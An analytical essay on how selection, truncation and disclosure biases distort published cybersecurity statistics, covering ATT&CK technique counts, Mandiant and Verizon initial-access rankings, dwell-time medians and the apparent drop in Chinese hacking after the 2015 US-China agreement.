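Security teams can't prepare for every technique, so many prioritise the ones that published cases mention most often. The resulting ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose that of 100 state intrusions, 60 rely on stolen credentials, such as passwords, and 40 on distinctive malware. A login with a valid password looks like ordinary work, so suppose only 10 percent of the credential cases reach the public record. Antivirus products can recognise the malware and security firms like to write about it, so suppose 40 percent of the malware cases do. The record would then hold 6 credential cases and 16 malware cases, so malware would account for 73 percent of recorded cases but only 40 percent of all the intrusions.

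### Reversing the distortion

Let $p_i$ be the true share of intrusions of kind $i$, and $r_i$ the chance that such an intrusion reaches the record. Its share of the record is then

$$q_i = \frac{p_i r_i}{\sum_j p_j r_j}$$

An analyst who knows the recording rates can work backwards from the recorded shares:

$$p_i = \frac{q_i / r_i}{\sum_j q_j / r_j}$$

In the example, each recorded credential case represents ten intrusions and each recorded malware case represents 2.5, which restores the original 60 and 40. As with the recorded odds, only the ratio between the rates matters.

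Nobody has measured this ratio for state intrusions, so an analyst has to guess it. The estimate depends heavily on the guess:

| Assumed recording rate of malware cases, relative to credential cases | Estimated share of malware |
|---|---|
| The same | 73% |
| Twice as high | 57% |
| Four times as high | 40% |
| Eight times as high | 25% |

Malware ranks first if the ratio is below about 2.7 and second if it is above. Two and four both seem like reasonable guesses, but they give opposite rankings.

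The correction also magnifies chance variation in the number of recorded cases. If 9 credential cases had reached the record instead of 6, the estimated number of credential intrusions would rise from 60 to 90, and the estimated share of malware would fall from 40 to 31 percent.

These formulas apply to mutually exclusive kinds of intrusion, such as initial access vectors. But most intrusions involve many techniques, and a report may omit some. If investigators document one technique in 90 percent of the cases where attackers used it, and another in only 30 percent, the first will look three times as common relative to the second as it really is, even if every intrusion reaches the record.

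### The biases in ATT&CK's examples

MITRE's analysts build ATT&CK's examples of techniques from published reports. *Turning Intelligence into Action with MITRE ATT&CK* (Nickels and Pennington, 2019) lists the biases in this material and separates those that MITRE introduces from those already present in its sources. At the time, MITRE had used about 400 sources, all freely available. Several of the examples in this table are hypothetical.

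| Origin | Bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Choice of sources | Security firms wrote 92 percent of the reports used for hacking groups, the press 5 percent and governments 3 percent |
| MITRE | Availability | An analyst coding a report thinks of familiar techniques and forgets rarer ones in the catalogue |
| MITRE | Novelty | A report of attackers altering data in transit gets more attention than yet another report of PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool |
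| Sources | Availability | A firm's investigators recognise behaviour they have met before and overlook the unfamiliar |
| Sources | Novelty | A firm prefers to write about a new hacking group than about a known one |
| Sources | Victim | A firm whose clients are mostly banks rarely sees attacks on start-ups |
| Sources | Visibility | A firm that monitors running programs but not network traffic misses techniques that only the traffic would reveal |
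| Sources | Production | A firm that publishes twenty reports a year affects the counts more than one that publishes two |

Some of these biases work against each other. Novelty bias favours rare techniques and availability bias favours familiar ones, so the list doesn't show whether the count for a particular technique is too high or too low. Nickels and Pennington advise adding different kinds of sources and using the counts to set priorities among known techniques rather than to make absolute comparisons.

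They published a top 20 anyway but called it imperfect. Communication over standard network protocols came first, followed by copying files to the victim's machine and gathering information about the system. None of the twenty is a way of getting into a system, and the two analysts asked their audience to consider why initial access was so poorly covered. One likely reason is that an analyst with a copy of some malware can work out what it does on a computer but often can't tell how it got there.

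*Attackers reveal their arsenal* has these biases too, because its 667 reports are ones that ATT&CK cites. The reports were published between 2008 and 2022 and contain 10,370 mentions of techniques. Of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques in the catalogue, 19 account for 37.3 percent of the mentions. The most common technique is gathering information about the victim's operating system and network, much as in MITRE's top 20. This agreement is weak confirmation because both results depend on MITRE's choice of reports.

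### Reports, incidents and alerts

A count of techniques also depends on whether one counts reports, victims or alerts. Suppose hackers exploit a software flaw to break into 50 companies, and a security firm describes the whole campaign in one report. Another group uses a stolen password to break into one famous company, and five firms each publish a report on it. Monitoring software raises 40 alerts at each of the 50 companies but one at the famous company.

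| What one counts | Software flaw | Stolen password | Share of the software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Incidents | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Alerts | 2,000 | 1 | More than 99.9% |

Report counts depend on what analysts find worth writing about, and alert counts depend on how sensitive the software is. Incident counts come closest to measuring what defenders want to know, but incidents are hard to define. Mandiant told SecurityWeek that its consultants may start one investigation and find three or four incidents, so it reports volume in hours worked.

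The Sightings project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense pooled more than a million security events, mainly alerts, from companies such as Fortinet and Verizon over 26 months. Software generated most of the events, and nearly 80 percent of the data had no manual check, so it may contain many false alarms. Labels are also partly subjective. If an attacker runs PowerShell from a valid account, one analyst may label the event as PowerShell and another as use of a valid account.

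Changes over time are especially hard to interpret. Modifying the Windows registry, a database of system settings, became the most reported technique in 2023, although contributors had seldom reported it before. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense could not tell whether attackers had started using it more or a contributor had changed its detection settings. A single contributor can also skew the counts by country. Brazil and Argentina had the most events after the United States because one company with many customers in those two countries supplied a lot of data.

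About 90 percent of the events came from Windows computers. The data contained no examples of 61 techniques, including 12 for cloud services and similar platforms. The lack of cloud data is a serious gap for technology companies, which keep much of their source code and customer data in the cloud.

Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) tried to combine 22 public sources, including M-Trends and Cyentia's own earlier work. Of the 193 techniques in the catalogue, 36 percent appeared in none of the sources, and neither did 85 percent of the 401 sub-techniques. The sub-technique figure overstates the gap because only 13 of the sources reported sub-techniques. The sources also had little information about what attackers do before they break in, such as researching a target, because most of this happens where the victim has no sensors. Attackers may therefore routinely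 use some of the unreported techniques.

Cyentia could not average the sources' percentages, because some were shares of cases, others shares of detections and others shares of all the techniques observed. One source, which had studied only ransomware, reported that attackers encrypted data in 100 percent of its cases. Cyentia therefore converted the percentages to rankings and averaged those. The rankings still differed greatly between types of source. Nine of the ten most frequent techniques in collections of public information were missing from the top tens of incident responders, managed security providers and monitoring software.

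### When investigators don't know how the intruder got in

Exploits of software flaws were the initial access vector in 33 percent of Mandiant's 2024 investigations in which the vector was known. The introduction to the firm's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives this as a share of all its 2024 investigations, but the figure leaves out the 34 percent with an unknown vector. The 2026 edition also leaves out such intrusions. Ali and Hicks give the share of exploits as 34 percent, but the difference hardly affects what follows.

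If $s$ is a vector's share of the known cases and $u$ is the share of all cases with an unknown vector, then the vector's share of all cases lies between

$$s(1-u) \quad \text{and} \quad s(1-u) + u$$

The lower limit assumes that none of the unknown cases began with a given technique, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. Exploits began 33 percent of known cases, and known cases are 66 percent of the total, so the lower limit for exploits is about 22 percent. Adding the 34 percent of cases that are unknown gives an upper limit of about 56 percent. Stolen credentials began 16 percent of known cases, so their limits are about 11 and 45 percent.

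The two ranges overlap, so stolen credentials could have been the more common vector. That would require about a third of the unknown cases to have begun with stolen credentials if none began with an exploit, or about two-thirds if every unknown case began with one or the other.

Mandiant's published percentages represent all its cases only if the unknown ones resemble the known ones, which is unlikely. According to Mandiant, intrusions involving the Brickstorm malware lasted 393 days on average, far longer than the 90 days that logs are usually kept. Unknown cases are therefore probably longer and stealthier than the rest, and a larger share of them are likely to be espionage.

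It is unclear which entry method this makes look more common. Many spies get in through flaws in network devices that keep few logs, so exploits could be more common among unknown cases than known ones. But a login with a stolen password may look normal even when the logs survive.

Missing evidence can also move a case from one category to another. Mandiant says its stolen-credentials category typically includes cases in which the first sign of malicious activity is a login with a valid password. If the hackers got the password through a deceptive email that is gone by the time investigators arrive, the investigators may record stolen credentials even though the intrusion began with phishing.

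### Why Mandiant's and Verizon's rankings differ

Mandiant's latest figures cover 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers October 2024 to November 2025 and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, police forces and insurers. Exploits rank first in both, with nearly the same share, but the rankings differ after that.

| Initial access vector | Mandiant, 2025 | Verizon, 2026 edition |
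|---|---|---|
| Exploits of software flaws | 32% | 31% |
| Email phishing (Mandiant) or phishing (Verizon) | 6% | 16% |
| Voice phishing (Mandiant) or pretexting (Verizon) | 11% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials (Mandiant) or credential abuse (Verizon) | 9% | 13% |
| Access gained earlier by another group | 10% | Not among its listed vectors |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the firms define their categories. Mandiant separates phishing by email from phishing by telephone. Verizon separates phishing from pretexting, in which the attacker wins the target's trust with an invented story, often by telephone but sometimes by email or text message. Adding each firm's two categories gives 17 percent for Mandiant and 22 percent for Verizon, a much smaller gap than the one between 6 and 16 percent.

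Mandiant also counts "prior compromise" as a vector, meaning that one group broke in and passed the access to another. Many of these intrusions began with a malicious website or advertisement, so a firm that traced them back further would categorize them differently. The count for stolen passwords depends on which stages of an attack are included. Verizon found that credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of breaches, while CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* puts its share at 39 percent when it is counted at any stage.

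The two firms' denominators also differ. Verizon counts breaches, meaning incidents in which data was confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, and its vector figures exclude breaches caused by error or by people misusing their own access. Mandiant includes insiders, who make up 6 percent of its known vectors. Excluding them would raise Mandiant's share of exploits from 32 to 34 percent.

Verizon's chart is labeled as showing shares of known vectors, and it gives a total of 19,905 breaches. The report covers just over 22,000 breaches, so either Verizon's contributors knew the vector in about 90% of them or the chart's total includes cases where it was unknown. A share that high would be surprising, because Mandiant's investigators couldn't find out how the attackers got in for a third of their 2024 cases.

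Finally, the firms see different mixtures of crime. Ransomware was involved in 48 percent of Verizon's breaches but only 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, prior compromise was the most common vector at 30 percent, followed by exploits at 27 percent. By the reweighting formula, if Mandiant had the same proportion of ransomware as Verizon, and investigators identified the vector equally often in all kinds of cases, exploits would still come first at about 30 percent. Prior compromise would rise from 10 to 18 percent and take second place, while voice phishing would fall from 11 to about 7 percent.

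The ranking changes more for intrusions into cloud services, where Mandiant found voice phishing in 23 percent of cases and exploits in 6 percent. The overall ranking could mislead a technology company that keeps its most valuable data in the cloud.

Neither ranking is specific to states, and criminals account for most of Verizon's breaches. Exploits were the vector in 38 percent of Verizon's breaches at manufacturers and 34 percent in education, where espionage was a motive in 15 and 21 percent. They were the vector in 22 percent in finance and 20 percent in health care, where espionage was a motive in only 2 or 3 percent. This fits the idea that spies favour exploits, as do the American advisories from 2024, but the comparison is weak evidence because the four industries differ in many other ways.

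### Which rankings survive?

These rankings can be tested in the same way as CrowdStrike's ranking of countries, by dividing the top technique's share by that of a lower-ranked one. The result is how many times more likely the top technique would have to be to get recorded if the two were equally common in reality.

| Ranking | Recorded figures | Factor needed to cancel the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits over email phishing (Mandiant) | 32% and 6% | 5.3 |
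| Exploits over stolen credentials (Mandiant) | 32% and 9% | 3.6 |
| Exploits over voice phishing (Mandiant) | 32% and 11% | 2.9 |
| Voice phishing over prior compromise (Mandiant) | 11% and 10% | 1.1 |
| Exploits over credential abuse (Verizon) | 31% and 13% | 2.4 |
| Exploits over phishing (Verizon) | 31% and 16% | 1.9 |
| An average top-19 technique over an average other one (*Attackers reveal their arsenal*) | 204 and 11 mentions | 18 |

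The lead of the 19 most common techniques, as a group, is probably real, because although a few of the others may be 18 times harder to notice, hardly all of them are. The order within the group is much less certain. Gathering information about the victim's systems also ranks high in Cyentia's comparison, which used many sources that don't depend on MITRE's choice of reports, so it is safe to assume that intruders commonly do this once inside.

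The finding that exploits are more common than email phishing also looks fairly solid. A phishing email often leaves a copy in a mailbox, and employees may report it, whereas an exploited network device may leave almost no evidence. Correcting for this would widen the gap. The main doubt is about phishing cases that investigators recorded as stolen credentials because the email was gone.

The apparent decline of email phishing is less certain. Mandiant's figure fell from 22 percent in 2022 to 6 percent in 2025, but Mandiant refined its phishing categories in 2025, and Verizon's figure for phishing stayed at 16 percent in its last two editions. Voice phishing's second place in Mandiant's ranking is even less certain, because it leads prior compromise by only one percentage point, and a different proportion of ransomware cases would be enough to reverse the order.

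The lead of exploits over stolen credentials matters most to a company deciding what to defend first, but it disappears under a plausible correction for selection bias. A valid login is so hard to distinguish from normal work that the record could well undercount stolen credentials, relative to exploits, by a factor of three or four, even before considering intrusions whose vector is unknown. Sources have also differed on the order. For roughly the same period in 2024, Mandiant put exploits ahead by 33 to 16 percent, while Verizon put credential abuse ahead by 22 to 20 percent.

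Ali and Hicks also cite figures from 121 risk and vulnerability assessments by CISA, in which valid accounts made up 54 percent of initial access vectors. These assessments avoid the problem of undiscovered intrusions because testers know how they got in. But the results reflect which methods work for testers, who have little reason to use a secret software flaw in an exercise. The evidence places both exploits and stolen credentials among the main ways into a technology company, but it doesn't establish which state hackers use more.

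## What do published dwell times measure?

Investigators can measure an intrusion's dwell time only after the intrusion is discovered. Dwell time statistics therefore leave out intruders who are still hidden and those who left unnoticed, the ones a company has most reason to worry about.

The best-known series comes from M-Trends, in which Mandiant has reported the median dwell time in its investigations for each year since 2011.

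| Year | Median (days) | Year | Median (days) | Year | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

Taken at face value, published dwell times show that the typical intrusion is now discovered in about a thirtieth of the time it took in 2011. M-Trends 2025 described the rise from 10 to 11 days as the first since the reports began, but Mandiant's table shows an earlier rise, from 99 to 101 days in 2017.

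### What the 14 days combine

The median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korea's fake remote workers, almost nine times the overall median. The Brickstorm espionage cases averaged 393 days, but that isn't comparable with a median because a few very long cases can raise an average. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, an average of 393 days would correspond to a median of 272.

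The Brickstorm average may also come from very few cases. Mandiant's 2025 percentages by industry and by dwell time are both consistent with a total of 412 investigations. The firm found Brickstorm in 1.2 percent of its investigations, which would be five cases. If the average is based on those five, and one lasted 900 days, the other four averaged 266 days.

Mandiant attributes the latest rise, from 11 to 14 days, largely to long-term espionage and the North Korean workers. Its detailed figures support this only in part. Intrusions lasting one to six months became more common, but the share lasting more than six months fell from 13.4 to 11.6 percent. The share discovered within a week also fell, from 45.1 to 41.5 percent. With about 400 cases a year, chance alone could easily produce changes of this size. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the 2025 median runs from 10 to 20 days.

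Ransomware also fell from 21 to 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations, although the two editions word the category slightly differently. Victims usually learn of ransomware within days. If between 70 and 100 percent of ransomware cases are discovered within about two weeks, the drop in ransomware's share alone would have raised the median to between 14 and 18 days. The rise therefore isn't good evidence that intruders have become harder to find.

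### How ransomware lowers the median

Suppose that the median dwell time is always 5 days for ransomware and 122 days for espionage, that the chance of discovery is constant within each kind, and that only the mix of the two changes.

| Share of ransomware | Median for espionage (days) | Overall median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 122 | 103 |
| 25% | 122 | 71 |
| 40% | 122 | 33 |
| 50% | 122 | 17 |
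| 60% | 122 | 11 |

The overall median falls by almost 90 percent, although nobody discovers spies any faster. Ransomware has made up a smaller share of Mandiant's work than it does in the lower rows, but other crimes that quickly become obvious lower the median in the same way.

Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* reported that ransomware rose from 14 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2019 to 25 percent in 2020, while the overall median dwell time fell from 56 days to 24. According to SecurityWeek, the 2020 median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for all other investigations.

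The growth of ransomware explains roughly 11 days of the 32-day fall in the median, assuming every ransomware case in 2020 came to light within that year's overall median of 24 days. Ransomware made up 25 percent of the 2020 cases, so the half that came to light by day 24 would also have included another 25 percent that were not ransomware, or a third of all non-ransomware cases. Half of the non-ransomware cases had come to light by day 45. Interpolating between these two points gives an overall median of about 35 days if ransomware had stayed at 14 percent of cases. The rest of the fall came from quicker discovery of other intrusions, or from a change in what those intrusions were.

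The published figure fell similarly in 2023, from 16 days to 10. An announcement carried by TMCnet (2024) said the fall was probably due to ransomware, which had grown from 18 to 23 percent of cases. By the same kind of calculation, that growth could explain at most about four of the six days. A Google Cloud post acknowledged the role of ransomware but called the fall "a big win for defenders".

If ransomware were the only cause of the long decline, intrusions lasting more than six months would make up a steady share of non-ransomware cases. The last column of this table assumes that no ransomware case lasted that long.

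| Year | Share of ransomware | Over six months, all cases | Over six months, excluding ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | 30% | 35% |
| 2020 | 25% | 21% | 28% |
| 2022 | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| 2023 | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| 2024 | 21% | 13% | 17% |
| 2025 | 13% | 12% | 13% |

Long intrusions became much rarer even among cases without ransomware, which is reasonably good evidence that something besides ransomware changed. Discovery may have become faster, or other crimes that come to light quickly, such as data theft followed by a demand for money, may have increased. The yearly series doesn't separate espionage from other intrusions, so it can't show whether anyone discovers spies faster than in 2019.

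Long cases still occur. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* reports that 8 percent of Mandiant's 2021 investigations involved dwell times of more than a year and a half, when the median that year was 21 days.

Another firm's customers can produce the opposite trend. The median dwell time in Sophos (2022) rose from 11 days in 2020 to 15 in 2021, while Mandiant's fell from 24 to 21. Sophos attributed the increase to criminals who break into systems, quietly explore them and then sell the access to others.

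### When the total and its parts move in opposite directions

A changing mixture of groups can even reverse the trend in their total. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can occur when the groups carry different risks and the most vulnerable group grows fastest. *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong* (Jardine, 2017) examines the paradox in security statistics.

Jardine simulated savvy internet users, naive users, and connected devices such as cameras. The devices were the easiest to hack and multiplied fastest. On average over 1,000 runs, the share hacked fell from 44 to 35 percent for savvy users, from 59 to 50 percent for naive users, and from 67 to 65 percent for devices. Yet the combined share rose from 45 to 61 percent. Jardine concludes that the apparent decline in online security may be an illusion. But he chose the hacking rates himself, so his simulation shows only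 that the combined share could easily rise while each group's share falls.

With dwell times, the paradox is more likely to make security look better than it is. In this invented example, both kinds of intrusion take longer to discover in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for ransomware | 5 days | 6 days |
| Average for espionage | 300 days | 330 days |
| Share of ransomware | 20% | 60% |
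| Overall average | 241 days | 136 days |

The overall average still falls by more than 40 percent. The published figures for 2020 and 2021 don't show a full reversal, because the median for intrusions without ransomware also fell, from 45 to 36 days, according to Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises*. Dwell times for espionage alone could have risen without these figures showing it.

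### Cases that are still hidden when the data end

Separating espionage from ransomware doesn't solve the problem of truncation. Take the earlier model in which intrusions come to light at a constant rate, and suppose that discovery takes 600 days on average. The share discovered within $t$ days is then

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/600}$$

and half come to light within 600 × ln 2, or 416 days.

If a group of intrusions all began on the same day, only 46 percent would have come to light a year later, half of them within about 155 days. An analyst who saw only the discovered cases would therefore report a median of about 155 days instead of the whole group's 416. This error shrinks slowly as the analyst waits longer.

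| Time since the intrusions began | Share discovered | Median among those discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 155 days |
| 2 years | 70% | 260 days |
| 5 years | 95% | 388 days |
| 10 years | More than 99% | 415 days |

This error affects any study that groups intrusions by when they began, such as an early report on a new campaign. Reporting delays distort recent incident counts in a related way. M-Trends instead groups cases by the year of the investigation, which avoids the error if intrusions start at a constant rate and are all eventually discovered. The cases discovered in any year then include the right proportion of old intrusions, and their median dwell time is 416 days.

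If intrusions are becoming more common, there are too few old ones. With growth of 50 percent a year, an intrusion that comes to light after two years dates from a time when intruders were breaking in less than half as often. In this model, growth has the same effect on the measured dwell time as a higher discovery rate. The discovery rate is 365/600, or 0.608 per year, and growth of 50 percent adds ln 1.5, or 0.405:

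$$\text{observed median} = \frac{\ln 2}{0.608 + 0.405} \approx 0.68 \text{ years} \approx 250 \text{ days}$$

The measured median is 40 percent too low, even though every intrusion eventually comes to light. If intrusions instead became 20 percent rarer each year, the measured median would be too high, settling at about 660 days, because most cases coming to light would date from years when intrusions were more common. Measured dwell time may therefore fall partly because intrusions are increasing, or rise partly because they are decreasing.

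### Why better detection can raise the figure

Long intrusions are overrepresented among those under way on a given day. Suppose that 100 noisy intrusions, lasting 30 days on average, and 100 quiet ones, lasting 600 days, begin each year. On a typical day, about 8 noisy and 164 quiet intrusions are under way, so 95 percent of those in progress are quiet.

Among quiet intrusions, too, longer ones are more likely to be under way on any given day. If nobody interrupted them, the quiet intrusions under way that day would last an average of 1,200 days from start to finish, twice the average for all quiet intrusions.

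A new detection tool works somewhat like a search on one day. When a company first monitors its routers, for example, it may discover intruders who have been there for years. Suppose a group of companies discovers 100 intrusions in a year, with a median dwell time of 10 days. The next year it discovers another 100 with the same median, and a new tool reveals 60 more that began over a year earlier. The overall median rises from 10 days to about 23, and the average rises far more, even though the companies are safer because they now know about those 60 intruders.

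Mandiant seems to have seen this in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its median dwell time rose from 106 days in 2016 to 175 in 2017. Its *M-Trends 2018* attributes the increase to national police forces, which had started to notify more victims and had uncovered old attacks. The median was 305 days for victims in the region who learned of an intrusion from outsiders and 24.5 days for those who noticed it themselves. Stuart McKenzie, a vice-president at Mandiant, called the rise disappointing but told Infosecurity Magazine (*EMEA Attack Dwell Time Hits 175 Days*) that uncovering such old attacks was "obviously a positive development".

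The start dates of discovered intrusions can help distinguish better detection from stealthier intruders, which one year's median dwell time can't do. If a new tool has uncovered a backlog, the number of discoveries should jump, many of the additional cases should be old, and dwell times should fall again once the backlog is gone. If intruders have become stealthier, the number of discoveries should fall at first and the longer dwell times should persist.

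### Intruders who leave unnoticed

The calculations so far assume that intruders stay until somebody discovers them. Many probably leave once they have what they came for, and if nobody finds their traces later, their intrusions never enter the data. Published dwell times can therefore be short even when detection is poor.

With the same risk of discovery as before, the median dwell time would be 416 days if every intruder stayed until discovered. If intruders instead leave at a constant rate, after 200 days on average when nobody discovers them, defenders catch only a quarter of them, and the median dwell time among those caught is 104 days. If intruders finish their work and leave after 20 days on average, defenders catch only 3 percent, and the median falls to 13 days. The median improves by almost 90 percent between these two cases, even though defenders catch a much smaller share of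 intruders.

Intruders can do serious damage in a short stay. According to Google Cloud, Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients at their request to test their defenses, achieve their objectives in five to seven days on average. Spies who want a continuing supply of emails have a reason to stay, but those who want one copy of a company's source code may not. The long-term espionage cases that Mandiant investigates may therefore reveal little about quick thefts.

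The choice of investigator also biases published dwell times, but in the opposite direction, making them look longer. Mandiant suggested in its 2018 edition that its statistics lean towards victims who learned of an intrusion from somebody else, because a company that failed to notice an intruder is less confident that it can investigate alone. Such intrusions tend to have lasted longer by the time they are discovered. The statistics also omit short intrusions that companies handle without Mandiant.

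### When old logs disappear

An investigator can date the start of an intrusion only from the evidence that survives. M-Trends has therefore defined dwell time as starting at the "first evidence of compromise", which may be much later than the first access. Scott Runnells, an incident-response specialist at Mandiant, told SecurityWeek that as dwell time increases, some of the more critical data "falls out of the records".

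If the usual 90 days of logs are the only evidence, an intrusion that began 400 days before discovery will appear to have lasted 90 days. The Brickstorm average of 393 days shows that investigators can date the start of an intrusion from other or older evidence, though perhaps not in every case.

Expired logs can distort the median even if they affect only half of the victims. In the earlier example, the true median was 416 days. Suppose that half of those victims have only 90 days of logs, while the others have complete evidence. About 14 percent of all intrusions last less than 90 days, and investigators measure those correctly. Another 43 percent last longer but appear to have lasted exactly 90 days. Together these make up 57 percent of cases, so the measured median is 90 days.

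When investigators can't date the start of an intrusion, they would do better to record it as lasting at least 90 days than to leave it out, because leaving out such cases would remove mainly the long ones. Survival models can handle lower limits of this kind. Longer log retention makes the measurement more accurate, and it may raise published dwell times even if intruders stay no longer than before.

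### Which figure suits which question?

The overall median of 14 days describes the middle of Mandiant's mixture of cases in 2025. Few planning questions are about that mixture.

| Planning question | Most useful figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly does ransomware become apparent? | The median for ransomware alone, which was 5 days in 2020 | The victim may notice only when the damage is done |
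| How far back should investigators look after discovering a spy? | The longest espionage cases, with the 122-day median as a rough midpoint | Expired logs can make long intrusions look short |
| How many companies have an intruder now? | The average length of intrusions, multiplied by the rate at which they begin | Nobody knows either number for state intrusions |
| Are defenders discovering intruders faster? | Dwell times for one kind of intrusion, grouped by start date and followed for equally long | Intruders who leave unnoticed are still missing |
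| What share of intruders does anybody discover? | None of the published dwell times | All of them exclude undiscovered intrusions |

The number of companies with an intruder depends on the average length of stay, because long stays add to the total time intruders spend inside. If spies break into 10 of 1,000 companies each year and stay for 600 days on average, about 16 of the 1,000 companies have an intruder at any moment. Using the median of 416 days would give only about 11.

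A company deciding how long to keep its logs also needs more than a median, since logs that cover only the typical case will miss the start of half the intrusions. If Brickstorm intrusions last 393 days on average and their chance of discovery is constant, the following shares would have begun within the period that the logs cover:

| Logs kept for | Intrusions whose start the logs cover |
|---|---|
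| 90 days | 20% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 2 years | 84% |
| 905 days | 90% |

Mandiant advises companies to keep administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. By this estimate, a year of logs would still not cover the start of about two in five intrusions like the Brickstorm ones. The true proportion could well be higher, because the 393-day average excludes any Brickstorm intrusions still undetected when Mandiant calculated it.

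## Can the record show which defences work?

Suppose that the public record contains 50 companies that suffered state intrusions, and that 40 of them used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A reader might conclude that MFA does little against state hackers. But that depends on how many companies use MFA and have no intrusion on record. If 1,000 companies were exposed, the same 50 cases could mean opposite things:

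| Share of the 1,000 companies using MFA | Intrusion rate with MFA | Intrusion rate without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 of 950 (4.2%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 60% | 40 of 600 (6.7%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |

The record can't show which row is right, because it leaves out the attempts that defences repelled and the companies that nobody attacked. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often a defence fails.

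Counting incidents per company can reverse a ranking based on total incidents. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) finds that companies with revenues below $100 million account for the largest share of publicly known incidents. But companies with revenues above $100 billion have about 620 times the share expected from their number, while those below $10 million have about half. The incident rate of the largest companies is therefore almost 1,200 times that of the smallest. Part of this gap is probably due to differences in disclosure. If incidents at the smallest companies are a hundred times less likely to become public, as the insurance comparison by Verisk's researchers suggested, the true ratio is about 12.

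### Why the safer company can look worse

An otherwise fair comparison of two companies can mislead if one is better at noticing intruders, even if both disclose every intrusion they discover.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Share discovered | 80% | 20% |
| Intrusions on record | 8 | 4 |
| Intrusions still hidden | 2 | 16 |

Company A suffers half as many intrusions as company B but records twice as many. If B copied A's defences and monitoring, its recorded intrusions would rise from 4 to 8 while its actual intrusions fell from 20 to 10. B's directors might well conclude that they had wasted their money. Better detection can similarly make dwell times look worse.

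The true totals of 10 and 20 don't reveal whose defences are stronger either. If hackers tried 20 times to break into A and 2,000 times to break into B, A's defences failed half the time and B's only 1 percent of the time. The number on record is a product of three things:

$$\text{recorded intrusions} = \text{attempts} \times P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{success})$$

A defence is supposed to lower the second factor, but a change in the count could come from any of the three. *SoK*, by Woods and Böhme, shows how simple statistics can therefore make higher security spending, or even installing software updates, appear to go with more break-ins.

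A company can also make the opposite mistake and credit a new defence for a drop in discovered intrusions that has another cause. Suppose A buys a product that blocks malware on laptops, and the intruders move to network devices that A doesn't monitor. They still break in 10 times a year, but A now discovers only 20 percent of the intrusions. Its count falls from 8 to 2, so intrusions appear to have fallen by 75 percent.

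Governments have the same difficulty. In 2024 the office that coordinates US cybersecurity policy told auditors that measures of outcomes "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general", according to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*. The think tank points out that incidents in one industry may fall because its defences are working or because attackers have moved to another.

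### Did the 2015 agreement reduce Chinese hacking?

The best-known attempt to judge a defensive policy from recorded intrusions concerns a 2015 agreement between the United States and China. In September of that year, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

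Nine months later, FireEye, an American security firm that then owned Mandiant, published *Redline Drawn* (2016). It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. FireEye knew of 262 cases between early 2013 and mid-2016 in which these groups had got into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The data came from Mandiant's investigations and from FireEye's monitoring services and products.

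FireEye counted the intrusions active in each month. The count peaked at just over 70 in September 2013 and had fallen to 10 by the beginning of September 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives counts of more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016.

*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But about nine-tenths of the decline in espionage came before the agreement in which China made that promise. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014 and called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes".

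The counts for the months after the agreement are also too low, because they leave out intrusions that nobody had yet discovered. The blog emptywheel suggested at the time that the numbers might rise as companies called FireEye in about older break-ins. Mandiant's median dwell time for 2015 was 146 days. If intrusions come to light at a constant rate with that median, a rough calculation suggests that only about 16 percent of those active in mid-May 2016 would have been discovered by the time FireEye published its study in late June. A count of just under five would then be consistent with about 30 active intrusions.

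The same correction raises the September 2015 figure only from 10 to about 13, because investigators had more time to discover those intrusions. FireEye's monitoring services may have found intrusions faster than Mandiant's median implies, which would shrink both corrections. Still, FireEye's data can't show whether Chinese hacking fell or rose after the agreement. The earlier fall is too large for delayed discovery to explain. Even with the 2011 median of 416 days, the corrected figure for September 2015 would be about 26, far below 70.

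### What could explain the earlier fall?

One explanation is that China held back under American pressure. The United States indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the decline began, and later prepared sanctions. The heads of the NSA and the CIA also reported a decline in 2016, and their agencies can observe hackers in ways that a security firm can't.

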